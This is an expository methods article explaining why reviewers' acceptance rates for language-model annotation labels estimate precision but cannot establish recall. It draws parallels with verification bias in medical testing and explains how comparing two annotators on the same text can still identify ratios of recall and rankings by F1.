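# Validating Language-Model Text Annotation Without a Complete Answer Key: What Human Acceptance Rates Measure and Why They Cannot Give Recall

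## Checking a model's labels when no complete answer key exists

Text annotation, which many social scientists call coding, means assigning categories to pieces of text so that researchers can count and compare them. The categories are called codes, the collection of texts is called a corpus, and a written codebook defines each code and the conditions for applying it. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) describe codebook entries with a definition, criteria for inclusion and exclusion, and examples. One codebook they use sorts short news reports about political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. Other codebooks are much smaller. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) use a single scale from 0 to 2 for how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial"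 scores 0. To score 2, the student has to say which tutorial, and that preparing means reading all five assigned articles.

People used to do all of this reading, but researchers now often give it to a large language model (LLM), a program that predicts how a text continues and can follow written instructions. The model receives the codebook and a passage, then returns one code, several codes or none. Any codes it returns are proposed labels, since no person has checked them yet.

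The way to check a model's labels that takes the least work is to review only the ones it proposed. A reviewer reads a passage with its label and confirms or rejects the label. The acceptance rate is the share of reviewed labels that are confirmed. A high rate suggests that most of the proposed labels are correct. But reviewers never see passages the model left unlabeled, so they can't notice any labels it should have proposed there.

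### Why the answer key is missing

An answer key, or gold standard, is a set of texts in which someone has recorded every correct label. A project with a key for its whole corpus can score a model with simple arithmetic. Few projects have one, and the oldest reason is that the corpus is too large to label completely.

Search engine researchers faced this problem decades before language models, because fully scoring a search system also requires judging every document for every query. A textbook chapter by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), gives figures for two test collections. The Cranfield collection, begun in the late 1950s, held 1,398 abstracts of aerodynamics articles and 225 queries, and its makers judged all of the roughly 315,000 pairs. The best-known later collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference, run by a US government institute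 since 1992. One of them has 150 topics and about 528,000 articles, or 79 million pairs, and assessors read only the documents that at least one competing system had ranked near the top.

A codebook multiplies the work in the same way. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, applied 72 codes to 2,560 messages from an AI platform for schoolteachers. A message may carry any number of codes, so a complete key to even this small corpus requires 184,320 yes-or-no decisions. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, paid crowdworkers about $500 per 1,000 short texts to mark errors, at a little over two minutes per text, while the model o3-mini did the job for $3.60. At the crowdworkers' rates, one human pass over 10,000 passages would take some 360 hours and cost $5,000. A funded project can afford that, but a million passages would cost $500,000.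 Labels from a single annotator would also be a weak gold standard.

Building the answer key for only a sample of the texts saves work, but a small sample may contain few or no examples of a rare code. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) used a model to sort 447 policy documents from online platforms into the seventeen categories of an EU database of content moderation decisions. They split the documents into chunks, and fewer than 4% of all chunk-category pairs were positive. Their annotator had time for 75 chunks, and a random sample of that size would have contained, on average, fewer than three examples of each category. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from leading journals and found that, in one case, only 50 of 68,000 posts had human labels. A random sample of 50 posts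 has a 60% chance of containing no examples of a code that applies to one post in a hundred.

Other projects could not write a complete key even with unlimited money, in some cases because they start without a fixed list of codes. In inductive or "open" coding, researchers derive the codes from the data as they read, instead of applying codes they chose beforehand, as in deductive coding. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, argue that a single correct answer contradicts the purpose of inductive coding, which is to capture as many aspects of the data as possible. They add that experts who rate a machine's codes may not notice that it consistently omits an important one, which is another form of the missed-label problem.

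Fixed codebooks have a related difficulty, since one passage may fit several codes equally well. Ranucci and colleagues point out that everything a platform prohibits also violates its terms. A specific category and the catch-all "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" can therefore both be correct, and the scheme has no rule for choosing between them. Trained people also differ in the codes they choose, as Liu and colleagues found when three coders applied the 72 codes independently after three rounds of practice together. On the roughly 285 messages that all three coded, the average overlap between two coders (the number of codes both used divided by the number either used) was 0.52.

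Liu and colleagues also showed an education researcher 855 pairs of code sets without saying who or what had produced them. The researcher preferred one set in 94% of the pairs, and so usually did not consider the two readings equally good. When the researcher had a preference between a human set and a model's set, the choices split 51.5% to 48.5%, so the human set was preferred only about half the time. Only one expert judged the pairs, so the results don't show whether another would have made the same choices.

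Even an existing answer key can be unreliable. Tai and Li describe a codebook for politicians' claims of credit. The original team's agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li take the gap as a sign that some of the original coding rules may never have been written down.

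The last difficulty concerns spans, which are stretches of words that an annotator marks inside a text. Annotators must decide for themselves how many spans a text contains and where each begins. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), three annotators marked passages of low-quality AI writing in news texts, and they averaged 3.72, 5.85 and 12.61 spans per item. Kasner and colleagues note that common agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa do not apply here because they require a fixed list of units. They instead gave partial credit based on how many characters two spans share. They also judged a sample of model annotations by hand, and the ones they found correct had only 24% overlap with the human annotations, or 51% if the category did not have to match. The human key was therefore far from complete, since it left out much of what the researchers accepted as correct. When they judged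 108 of the human annotations in the same way, they found 45% correct.

### Four cells and six measures

In a hypothetical corpus of 10,000 passages, a model proposes a particular code for 400. Reviewers read those 400, accepting the label for 360 and rejecting it for 40. Nobody reads the other 9,600. Each passage belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether the code applies and whether the model proposed it.

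| | Code applies | Code does not apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model proposed the code** | True positives (TP): 360 | False positives (FP): 40 | 400 |
| **Model did not propose it** | Missed labels, or false negatives (FN): *blank* | True negatives (TN): *blank* | 9,600 |
| **Total** | *blank* | *blank* | 10,000 |

The reviewers' judgments fill the top row. In the bottom row, only the total is known, by subtraction. Both column totals are also blank because each depends on a missing number from the bottom row. The entries 360 and 40 are correct only if the reviewers judged correctly, which is not safe to assume if seeing a suggested label makes people more likely to accept it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

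The usual measures are all ratios of these cells.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 360 / 400 = 0.90 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 360 / (360 + FN), unknown |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 720 / (760 + FN), unknown |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all passages | (360 + FN) / 10,000, unknown |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | FN / 9,600, unknown |
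| Coverage | (TP + FP) / all passages | 400 / 10,000 = 0.04 |

Precision is the share of proposed labels that are correct, and the acceptance rate estimates it. Recall is the share of all correct labels that the model proposed. The two can differ widely. On a development sample of 573 reports, each with a reference label, Tai and Li found a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46 for government attacks on civilians, one of the twelve event types in the Pakistan codebook. The model was usually right when it used this label, but it labeled more than half of the reports of such attacks as something else. Checking only the reports given this label would have revealed the precision but not the recall. In the running example, recall cannot be calculated because the reviews do not provide an estimate of the number of false negatives (FN).

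F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which simplifies to the formula in the table. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. *Evaluation in information retrieval* shows why this matters with an example in which one document in 10,000 is relevant and a system returns every document. Recall is 100% and precision is 0.01%, so their ordinary average is about 50%, while F1 is 0.02%.

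Prevalence is the share of passages to which the code actually applies. It varies widely between codes. Among the categories Tai and Li study, the catch-all "Other" makes up 6.5% of the Pakistan corpus, while "Descriptive" makes up 60.5% of the credit-claiming corpus. Low prevalence also makes accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, of little use here. Ranucci and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.940 for their classifier but an F1 of 0.351, and they call the accuracy uninformative. A classifier that assigned no categories at all would have had an accuracy of 0.962 on the same sample.

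A model can have a low false omission rate and still miss a large share of the passages that should have had a label. The false omission rate is the share of unlabelled passages that should have had the label, so its denominator is the 9,600 passages the model left unlabelled, most of which probably don't need it. Suppose 96 of those 9,600 should have had the label. The false omission rate would be only 1%, but the label would apply to 456 passages in all, and the model would have missed 21% of them.

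Coverage, the share of texts that received at least one label, can be calculated from the model's output without reviewers. It therefore doesn't measure whether the labels are correct. Coverage would be 4% whether all 400 proposals were right or all 400 were wrong, regardless of what the other 9,600 passages contain. In the data of Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o left 40.7% of messages without any code and the human coders left 2.2%, so coverage was 59.3% and 97.8%. The gap is a reason to suspect that the model missed labels, but that suspicion depends on the human coding. Without it, 59.3% coverage could equally mean that about four in ten messages deserve no code.

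The word also has other meanings in this literature. Ranucci and colleagues use it for the number of categories that appear anywhere in a platform's terms. The median platform has 12 of 14, which they treat as an upper bound because their classifier assigned categories too freely. Chen and colleagues use it for a coder's weighted share of the codes that a whole group of coders found.

### What "human validation" can mean

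"Human validation" of a model's labels can refer to several different procedures. Desai and colleagues distinguish two of them. If people verify a random sample of 100 model outputs, that is a test of face validity, meaning plausibility. Comparing the model's labels with labels that people produced tests convergent validity, meaning agreement with an accepted measurement of the same concept. They found no validation of any kind for eight of their 50 tasks. This section distinguishes three checks by which texts people read and whether they had seen the model's answer, because those differences matter for detecting missed labels.

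*Confirming proposed labels* is the procedure in the running example, and it serves to estimate precision and to remove wrong labels before the analysis.

In *blind labelling of a random sample*, people code passages drawn at random from the whole corpus without seeing the model's output. Their coding is used to estimate all four cells of the table, including the labels the model missed.

*Labelling a part exhaustively* means that annotators record every correct label in a limited portion of the corpus, which gives a direct measure of recall for that portion.

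With one code and short passages, a blind sample and an exhaustively labelled part of the data can be equivalent, because a careful yes or no on each passage gives a complete key for the sample. They differ when a text can hold many labels. *ABCD-LINK* (2025) deals with links between passages in different documents, where there are far more possible pairs than passages. Its annotators judged only the links the system suggested, which gave no estimate of true recall. The researchers therefore labelled every link in about a tenth of two datasets in a supplementary experiment.

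Studies also combine these checks. Ranucci and colleagues hid the model's labels from their annotator, as in a blind sample, but used the model's output to choose which chunks the annotator read. They chose 60 chunks with at least one proposed category, to get enough positives to estimate precision, and 15 with none, because reading only the chunks with proposals "would make recall unmeasurable". The resulting figures therefore describe those 75 chunks and not the corpus, and they acknowledge that 15 chunks support little inference about recall.

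One way to obtain an answer key, listed by Fang and colleagues, is to have a strong model, ideally not the one being tested, draft labels that people then verify. This is reasonable for their own scale, because every student receives a score and the verifier sees every score. It works less well for a code that a model can leave off. If the verifiers look only at the labels in the draft, they are again confirming proposed labels, and the key omits any labels the drafting model missed. A second model scored against that key isn't penalized for missing the same passages, and if it correctly labels one of them, that label counts as an error.

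## What reviewing only the proposed labels can determine

In the running example, a model proposed a code for 400 of 10,000 passages, and reviewers accepted 360 of those labels. If the reviewers made no mistakes, precision is exactly 0.90. Recall still depends on how many of the 9,600 unreviewed passages should have had the code, and the reviews don't rule out any number from 0 to 9,600.

### Two corpora with identical reviews

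These reviews could have come from either of two very different corpora. In one, the code applies to 40 of the unread passages, so the model found 360 of 400 correct labels. Recall is 90%, and F1 is 720 / (760 + 40), also 90%. In the other, the code applies to 3,240 of the unread passages, so the model found 360 of 3,600 correct labels. Recall is 10%, and F1 is 720 / (760 + 3,240), or 18%.

For both corpora, the reviewers read 400 passages, accept 360 and reject 40. Any method of calculating recall or F1 from those verdicts therefore gives the same result for both, and that result must be wrong for at least one.

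Let N be the number of passages, n the number of proposed labels, a the number accepted, and T the total number of correct labels, including the missed ones. Precision is a / n, recall is a / T, and F1 is 2a / (n + T). Only T is unknown. It is at least a, because reviewers have confirmed that many labels, and at most a + (N − n), which it would equal if every unread passage should have had the code.

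| Missed labels | Correct labels in all (T) | Recall | F1 | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 100% | 94.7% | 3.6% |
| 40 | 400 | 90% | 90% | 4.0% |
| 360 | 720 | 50% | 64.3% | 7.2% |
| 3,240 | 3,600 | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 9,600 | 9,960 | 3.6% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

Recall can therefore be anything from 3.6% to 100%, and F1 anything from 6.9% to 94.7%. The upper limit on F1 depends only on precision, P, which is the acceptance rate. When the model has missed nothing, T equals a and F1 is 2a / (n + a). Dividing the top and bottom by n gives 2P / (1 + P). An acceptance rate of 90% caps F1 at 94.7%, and an acceptance rate of 50% caps it at 66.7%.

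The lower limits depend on how much text the model left unlabelled, which here is 96% of the corpus. If the model had proposed the code for 8,000 passages and reviewers had accepted 7,200, at most 2,000 labels could be missing, and recall would be at least 78%. Reviewing the proposals can therefore give a useful lower limit on recall when a code is so common that the model applies it nearly everywhere, but it reveals very little about recall for a rare code.

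A researcher who knows the material may reasonably reject the bottom row of the table. If the researcher is sure that the code applies to no more than 10% of passages, T is at most 1,000, so recall is at least 36% and F1 at least 51%. These higher minimums come entirely from the researcher's prior belief about prevalence and are only as reliable as that belief.

Very low recall does occur in practice. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), several language models labelled Bengali social media posts that people had also labelled. The people marked 46 posts as hateful, and the models missed an average of 36.75 of them, a recall of about 20%. The models also missed 75% of the 35 posts that people had marked as sarcastic. The samples are small and some of the human labels may be wrong, but the results suggest that a recall of 10% or 20% is a realistic possibility.

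### Why more reviewing of the same labels does not help

Extra reviewing improves the estimate of precision. If reviewers read a random 100 of the 400 proposed labels and accept 90, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from roughly 0.84 to 0.96. Reading all 400 removes the sampling uncertainty. Asking three people to judge each label and taking the majority verdict reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

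None of this adds a verdict on any of the 9,600 other passages. The limits of 3.6% and 100% already assume that reviewers read every proposed label and judged each one correctly, so more reviewers can't narrow them. A larger corpus doesn't narrow them either. With 100,000 passages, 4,000 proposals and 3,600 acceptances, the lower limit on recall is 3,600 / 99,600, which is again 3.6%. Statisticians would call recall unidentified here, because even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine its value.

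### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. A screening test is usually cheap and harmless, but the definitive test, called the reference standard, may be a biopsy, so doctors tend to give it to people who screened positive. This creates verification bias, the distortion that arises when the chance of getting the definitive test depends on the result of the test under study. Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value."

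Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, works through an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. The screening test finds 80 of them and gives 90 false alarms, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 47%. If doctors check all 170 people who tested positive but only a tenth of the 830 who tested negative, they will find the 80 detected cases and, on average, 2 of the 20 missed ones. Calculating sensitivity from the checked people alone then gives 80 / 82, or 98%.

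The positive predictive value is still 47%, because it depends only on people who tested positive, and doctors checked all of them. For the same reason, an acceptance rate can be a sound estimate of precision even if the study has no information about recall.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales the checked people in each row up to the size of the whole row. Of the 83 checked people who tested negative, 2 had the disease, so the estimate for all 830 is 20. The estimated sensitivity is then 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%, which is the true value. Weighting each checked person by one divided by their chance of being checked gives the same result. People who tested negative had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so each of the two who had the disease counts as ten.

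Neither scaling nor weighting can correct the recall estimate when reviewers see only proposed labels. Scaling requires the share of checked unlabelled passages to which the code applies, but no unlabelled passages were checked, so that share is 0 / 0. Weighting fails because unlabelled passages have zero chance of being checked, which leaves none to weight. The uncorrected calculation is useless because every correct label that reviewers have seen is one the model proposed. Recall among the checked passages is therefore 360 / 360, or 100%, however many labels the model missed.

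The correction also assumes that the checked negatives resemble the unchecked ones. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* that this fails by design when a study checks no negatives, and they recommend checking a random share of them. Their own data, from a prostate cancer study, come close to this case. The 403 men each had three screening tests, and doctors advised a biopsy if any result was positive. Among the men with three negative results, 220 had no biopsy and one did, because a computer program had flagged a lesion on his scan. The basic correction estimates the number of cancers among the 220 unchecked men by multiplying 220 by the share of checked men who had cancer. With only one man checked, the estimate must be either 0 or 220.

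How the checked negatives were chosen matters as well as how many there are. Alonzo describes a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who took a stress test for heart disease. Doctors did the definitive test on 50 of the 80 who tested positive and 28 of the 407 who tested negative, and 15 of those 28 had the disease. Sensitivity is 74.1% before correcting for the unchecked patients and 24.0% after. The correction applies the same disease rate, more than half, to the other 379 patients who tested negative. If doctors picked the 28 because their symptoms were worrying, that rate is far too high for the others, and the true sensitivity is above 24%.

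Alonzo also describes a more cautious approach by Kosinski and Barnhart, who calculate every value the data allow. They call the result the test ignorance region, and for the stress test it includes sensitivities from about 10% to 83%. The range of 3.6% to 100% in the running example comes from the same kind of calculation.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) applies several corrections to one set of heart scans. Of 2,688 patients, 471 had the definitive test, including 44 of the 1,265 with a negative scan. The uncorrected sensitivity is 97.5%. The Begg and Greenes method lowers it to 81.9%, with a confidence interval from 68% to 93%, and a method that lets the chance of getting the definitive test depend on the disease itself gives 71.2%. The estimate therefore depends partly on assumptions even when a study has checked a few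 dozen negatives. It also depends on chance, since in an example from *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008), finding one missed case instead of two among 40 checked negatives raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%.

### Substitutes for checking unlabelled text

Methods for correcting automated text labels have the same requirement. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) proposes one called design-based supervised learning. Experts label a sample of the documents, and a statistical model uses that sample to predict the expert label of every document from the language model's label and other information. For each document in the sample, the method then adds a correction equal to the prediction error divided by the document's chance of selection. If researchers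 pick 100 of 10,000 documents at random, that chance is 0.01, so each error is multiplied by 100 because it represents the sampled document and 99 others that the experts did not label.

The method works however biased the language model's labels are, but researchers must know every passage's chance of being selected for review, and that chance must be above zero. Reviewing only the proposed labels sets it at 1 for the 400 passages with a label and 0 for the 9,600 without one. The method would then be unable to correct its predictions for the unlabelled passages, because it would have no record of the errors among them.

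Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the method to projects in which experts recheck only some of the human labels. A project can concentrate the rechecking where it expects errors, such as on cases where two coders disagree, but every group of cases must have a minimum chance of selection, so experts also recheck a few cases from the other groups.

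A project that has read no unlabelled text could take an estimate of prevalence or recall from an outside source. Arifin and Yusof mention a method for studies that check no negatives, which uses a probability distribution for how common the disease is. In the running example, a prevalence of 4% implies a recall of 90%, and a prevalence of 36% implies a recall of 10%. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse calculation, in which Levy and Kass took the sensitivity of a screening test for bacteria in urine as known and estimated prevalence. Anyone who knows prevalence or recall can calculate the other, but the accepted labels alone give neither. Researchers also often set out to measure prevalence itself, in which case assuming it defeats the purpose.

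A classifier trained on the reviewers' verdicts may predict the missing ones poorly, because the cases with known answers are not a random selection. Machine-learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to detect acute heart disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs), using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart examination. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among examined patients, but 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, among patients whom doctors had not tested.

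The two figures are not fully comparable, because the outcome for the examined patients was a procedure to restore blood flow, and for the untested ones it was a serious cardiac event within 30 days. Still, Schubert and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the reversal. Doctors examine a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, so a normal ECG can look like a sign of disease among the examined patients. With text, the model had labeled all 400 reviewed passages as fitting the code, so a classifier trained on them has no examples of the passages that the model misses.

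### What the accepted labels do settle

If the verdicts on the 360 accepted labels are correct, the code applies to at least 360 passages, and its prevalence is at least 3.6%. A researcher who only wants to know whether a kind of complaint occurs, or who needs a few hundred genuine examples to read closely, does not need to know the recall.

Researchers can also use this design to compare the recall of two annotators, whether models or people. Suppose a second annotator codes the same 10,000 passages and proposes the code for 900 of them, of which reviewers accept 630. Its precision is 0.70, compared with 0.90 for the first annotator. If T is the unknown number of passages to which the code applies, recall is 360 / T for the first annotator and 630 / T for the second. Dividing the second by the first cancels T and gives 630 / 360, or 1.75. The second annotator therefore found 1.75 times as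 many of the correct labels as the first, although the recall of each is still unknown.

The second set of reviews also lowers the upper limit on annotator 1's recall to 57%, because it shows that there are at least 630 correct labels. This rules out the corpus in which annotator 1 missed only 40 labels.

Medical statisticians use the same cancellation. In *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997) consider studies in which everyone takes two tests and doctors check only the people who are positive on at least one. Such a study can't give the sensitivity of either test directly, but it gives an unbiased estimate of the ratio of the two sensitivities. When one test finds more cases but also raises more false alarms, Chock and colleagues express the trade-off as the number of extra false positives for each extra true positive. Annotator 2 produced 270 more correct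 labels and 230 more wrong ones, or about 0.85 extra wrong labels for each extra correct one. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the project. If reviewers will remove the wrong labels anyway, the extra ones only take up reviewers' time.

### Ranking two annotators by F1

Sometimes the reviews also settle which annotator has the higher F1. With subscripts for the two annotators, their scores are 2a₁ / (n₁ + T) and 2a₂ / (n₂ + T). Annotator 2 has the higher score when

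a₂(n₁ + T) > a₁(n₂ + T).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with T gives

T(a₂ − a₁) > a₁n₂ − a₂n₁.

In the example, the left side is 270T and the right side is 360 × 900 − 630 × 400, or 72,000, so annotator 2 has the higher F1 if T exceeds about 267. Reviewers have already accepted 630 of annotator 2's labels, so T is at least 630 and annotator 2 must have the higher F1. The scores themselves remain unknown because they depend on T. If T is 630, they are 69.9% for annotator 1 and 82.4% for annotator 2, and if T is 3,600, they are 18% and 28%.

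Annotator 2 made 500 more proposals than annotator 1 and had 270 more accepted, which is 54% of the difference. When annotator 2 makes more proposals, the inequality holds exactly when this percentage is higher than half of annotator 1's F1. F1 can't exceed 100%, so half of it can't exceed 50%, and annotator 2 therefore has the higher F1 whatever T is. In general, an annotator that makes more proposals than another has the higher F1 if its lead in accepted proposals is more than half its lead in proposals.

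Reviews of the proposed labels don't always determine which annotator has the higher F1. Suppose annotator 2 had instead proposed 2,000 labels, of which reviewers accepted 600. Only 15% of its extra proposals would then be correct, and it would have the higher F1 only if T, the number of correct labels in the corpus, exceeded 2,000. If T were 1,000, annotator 1 would have an F1 of 51% and annotator 2 an F1 of 40%. If T were 4,000, the scores would be 16% and 20%. In this case, the researchers would need some information about the unread passages to choose a model by F1.

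### Conditions for the comparison

Both results require the two annotators to work on the same text, since T would otherwise not cancel. van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, explain how the comparison can go wrong in trials that give different tests to different people. Counting the detected cases in two equally large groups gives the ratio of sensitivities only if the disease is equally common in both. In one cervical cancer trial, some women took their own samples and others had a healthcare provider do it, and more women dropped out of the provider group. Women who avoid screening tend to have a higher risk, so those who remained in the provider group may have been healthier than the women who took their own samples. A researcher who runs one model on last year's posts and another on this year's has a similar problem if the topic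 has become more common.

The annotators must also use the same units. If one applies a code to a whole paragraph and the other applies it separately to three sentences in that paragraph, reviewers may accept one label from the first and three from the second, although both found the same thing. This can happen when annotators mark spans. In the study of AI "slop" described earlier, one annotator marked more than three times as many spans per item as another. Asking annotators whether or not a code applies to each passage avoids the problem.

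Finally, the verdicts must be correct, even if reviewers treat both annotators alike. Suppose they accept every correct label but also a third of the wrong ones. Then 340 of the 360 labels accepted for annotator 1 would be correct, but only 495 of the 630 accepted for annotator 2. The true ratio of recalls would be 1.46 instead of 1.75. Equal leniency favours annotator 2 because it proposed more wrong labels. The minimum count also falls, from 630 to 495.

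### What unknown recall does to findings

Many projects report the proportion of items with an accepted label as the prevalence of a code. In the running example, this figure is 3.6%. If the reviewers were right about every label, it equals the true prevalence multiplied by recall, so it is too low whenever the model missed anything. The true prevalence is 4% in the corpus with 40 missed labels and 36% in the one with 3,240.

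Removing wrong labels can make a count less accurate. In the corpus with 40 missed labels, the model proposes 400 labels, which equals the true total because the 40 wrong proposals offset the 40 missed labels. After the review removes the wrong ones, the count drops to 360, which is 10% too low. The remaining labels are better for almost any other use because each one is correct.

Comparisons between groups may still be valid when recall is low, provided recall is the same in each group. Suppose a code applies to 20% of one party's posts and 10% of another's, and the model finds half of the correct labels in each. The accepted labels then cover 10% and 5% of the posts. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5, but the first party's rate is still twice the second's. If the model instead finds half of the first party's labels and all of the second's, both rates are 10% and the difference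 disappears.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated this problem with 10,000 patient records. Half of the patients received a new antibiotic, and the annotator's task was to find records that mention a side effect. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale, meaning it multiplied the odds of a side effect by about 2.7. One simulated annotator missed 3% of the positive records among treated patients and 30% among untreated ones. It labeled 93.8% of all records correctly, but the analysis based on its labels estimated the drug's effect at 1.43, which would multiply the odds by about 4.2. The drug looked more dangerous than it was because the annotator had missed many side effects among untreated patients.

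Another annotator in the simulation missed 25% of positive records among treated patients and 1% among untreated ones. Its accuracy was almost the same, 93.6%, but the estimated effect was only 0.37. Yang and Wang also included an annotator that got 15% of all records wrong at random, which gave an estimate of 0.62. This annotator made more than twice as many errors as either of the others, yet its estimate was closer to the truth than 0.37 and only slightly closer than 1.43.

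Yang and Wang describe the two more accurate annotators as erring only by missing positive records. Every label these annotators propose is therefore correct, and competent reviewers would accept 100% of the labels from both, even though one set of labels exaggerates the drug's effect and the other hides most of it. A single recall figure for each annotator would not reveal this either, because the simulation's settings imply that both find roughly 85% of the positive records overall. A project that compares groups needs to know the recall in each group.

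Highly accurate labels don't guarantee reliable statistics either. In a simulated example by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

These results come from simulations with assumed error rates. Yang and Wang also reanalysed two published studies, replacing the human labels with those of language models. In a trial of a reading programme for young children, human scores gave an effect of 0.44 on essay quality, while scores from eight models gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. In a study of Russian state television, labels from some models reproduced the original finding that broadcasts tended to credit officials for good economic news, while labels from others suggested that broadcasts tended to blame officials for bad news. Every essay received a score, so missed labels can't explain the first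 result. But both reanalyses suggest that the errors of real models can differ between the groups a study compares, and reviewing only the proposed labels cannot detect such differences in the labels a model leaves out.

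## Studies that report how often reviewers accept the labels

Some annotation software has a built-in acceptance check. *LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) describes a package for studying the personalities of fictional characters. The package splits a book or film script into chunks of about two pages. A language model then lists what each character does, says or thinks in each chunk and adds traits such as "impulsive". For the check, the researcher rates a random selection of these annotations, each shown beside its passage, as correct, questionable or incorrect.

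In a test on the script of *The Simpsons Movie*, one researcher rated 100 annotations and found 95 correct, 4 questionable and 1 incorrect. The 95% interval for the share of correct annotations runs from 89% to 98%. Rosenbusch points out that these ratings do not account for relevant actions that the model failed to list.

The ratings support the claim that most of the listed actions belong to the right character and have a sensible trait attached, though they don't justify comparing how much each character does. The model listed 94 actions for Homer Simpson and 59 for Marge, but it may have skipped more of Marge's.

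### Similar accuracy, very different yield

Rosenbusch's other test shows that an acceptance check can miss a large difference in how many annotations a model produces. A model annotated Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* twice, marking behaviour that revealed how agreeable a character is or how much they favour social hierarchy. One run split the novel into 61 chunks, each a whole chapter, and the other used the default settings, which split it into 343. The chapter run produced 578 annotations and the default run 1,981, or 3.4 times as many. A rater judged 50 annotations from each run, and there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.668).

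The ratings could not have shown the gap in yield, because the rater judged 50 annotations from each run regardless of how many the run produced. The comparison is also an imprecise test of accuracy. If 90% of annotations were accurate in both runs, samples of 50 would leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the difference.

By the recall ratio in the previous section, the default run would have 3.4 times the recall if the runs were equally accurate and used the same units. The units may differ, though, because a model reading two pages at a time might list three insults in one speech separately, while a model reading the whole chapter might list them as one action.

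The default settings can also annotate the same action twice, because each chunk begins with the last three sentences of the previous one. If each of the 342 overlaps had produced one repeat, removing the repeats would leave 1,639 annotations, still 2.8 times as many as in the chapter run. Overlap is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap. Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from dividing actions more finely, and finding out would require matching the two lists action by action.

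The gap made little difference to Rosenbusch's findings. Characters who favoured hierarchy were less agreeable in both runs, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.82 across the ten most prominent characters. Rosenbusch would still choose the default run, because more annotations give more precise scores for each character. This holds only if the extra annotations are new evidence rather than the same actions counted again.

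### Asking reviewers whether anything is missing

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding check in its study of the values that Anthropic's Claude models express to users, such as "transparency" or "healthy boundaries". A Claude model read 308,210 conversations and described the values in each in a few words, without a fixed list of codes. This produced 3,307 different labels for Claude's own values. No human read these conversations, to protect users' privacy, so six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback.

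The reviewers had to think of the values they would have listed themselves, then check that the model's output covered these well and that its reasoning inferred neither too much nor too little. They judged that the output matched human judgment in 98.8% of conversations for Claude's values, 93.8% for users' values, and 90.0% for response type, a single label for how Claude reacted to the user's values.

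The pass rate measures more than acceptance of the listed values because a reviewer can fail an output for leaving something out. But each reviewer gave one verdict on the whole output, so the results don't show how many values the reviewers thought of or how many the model missed. In the main dataset, the model listed an average of four of Claude's values per conversation. If reviewers typically thought of five and considered four good coverage, the pass rate could be 98.8% with a recall of only 80%.

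In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), two researchers checked the labels that an AI agent had given to records of software changes. On a random sample of 293 records, they added 136 labels and removed 30. The agent's labels had 95.9% precision and 83.9% recall against the labels the researchers finally agreed on. An acceptance check would have recorded only the removals, so it could not have given recall. The paper treats the precision as an upper limit because the researchers started from the agent's labels, and the recall may be too high for the same reason.

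The 90.0% for response type is more informative than the other two figures because every conversation receives exactly one of seven labels. If the model chooses "strong support" when "mild support" is right, it has wrongly proposed one label and missed the other, so a reviewer who rejects the choice catches both errors. Recording the right label each time would also have given a rough recall for the more common labels. Huang and colleagues do report that one frequent error was choosing "strong support" when Claude had only written persuasive text on request.

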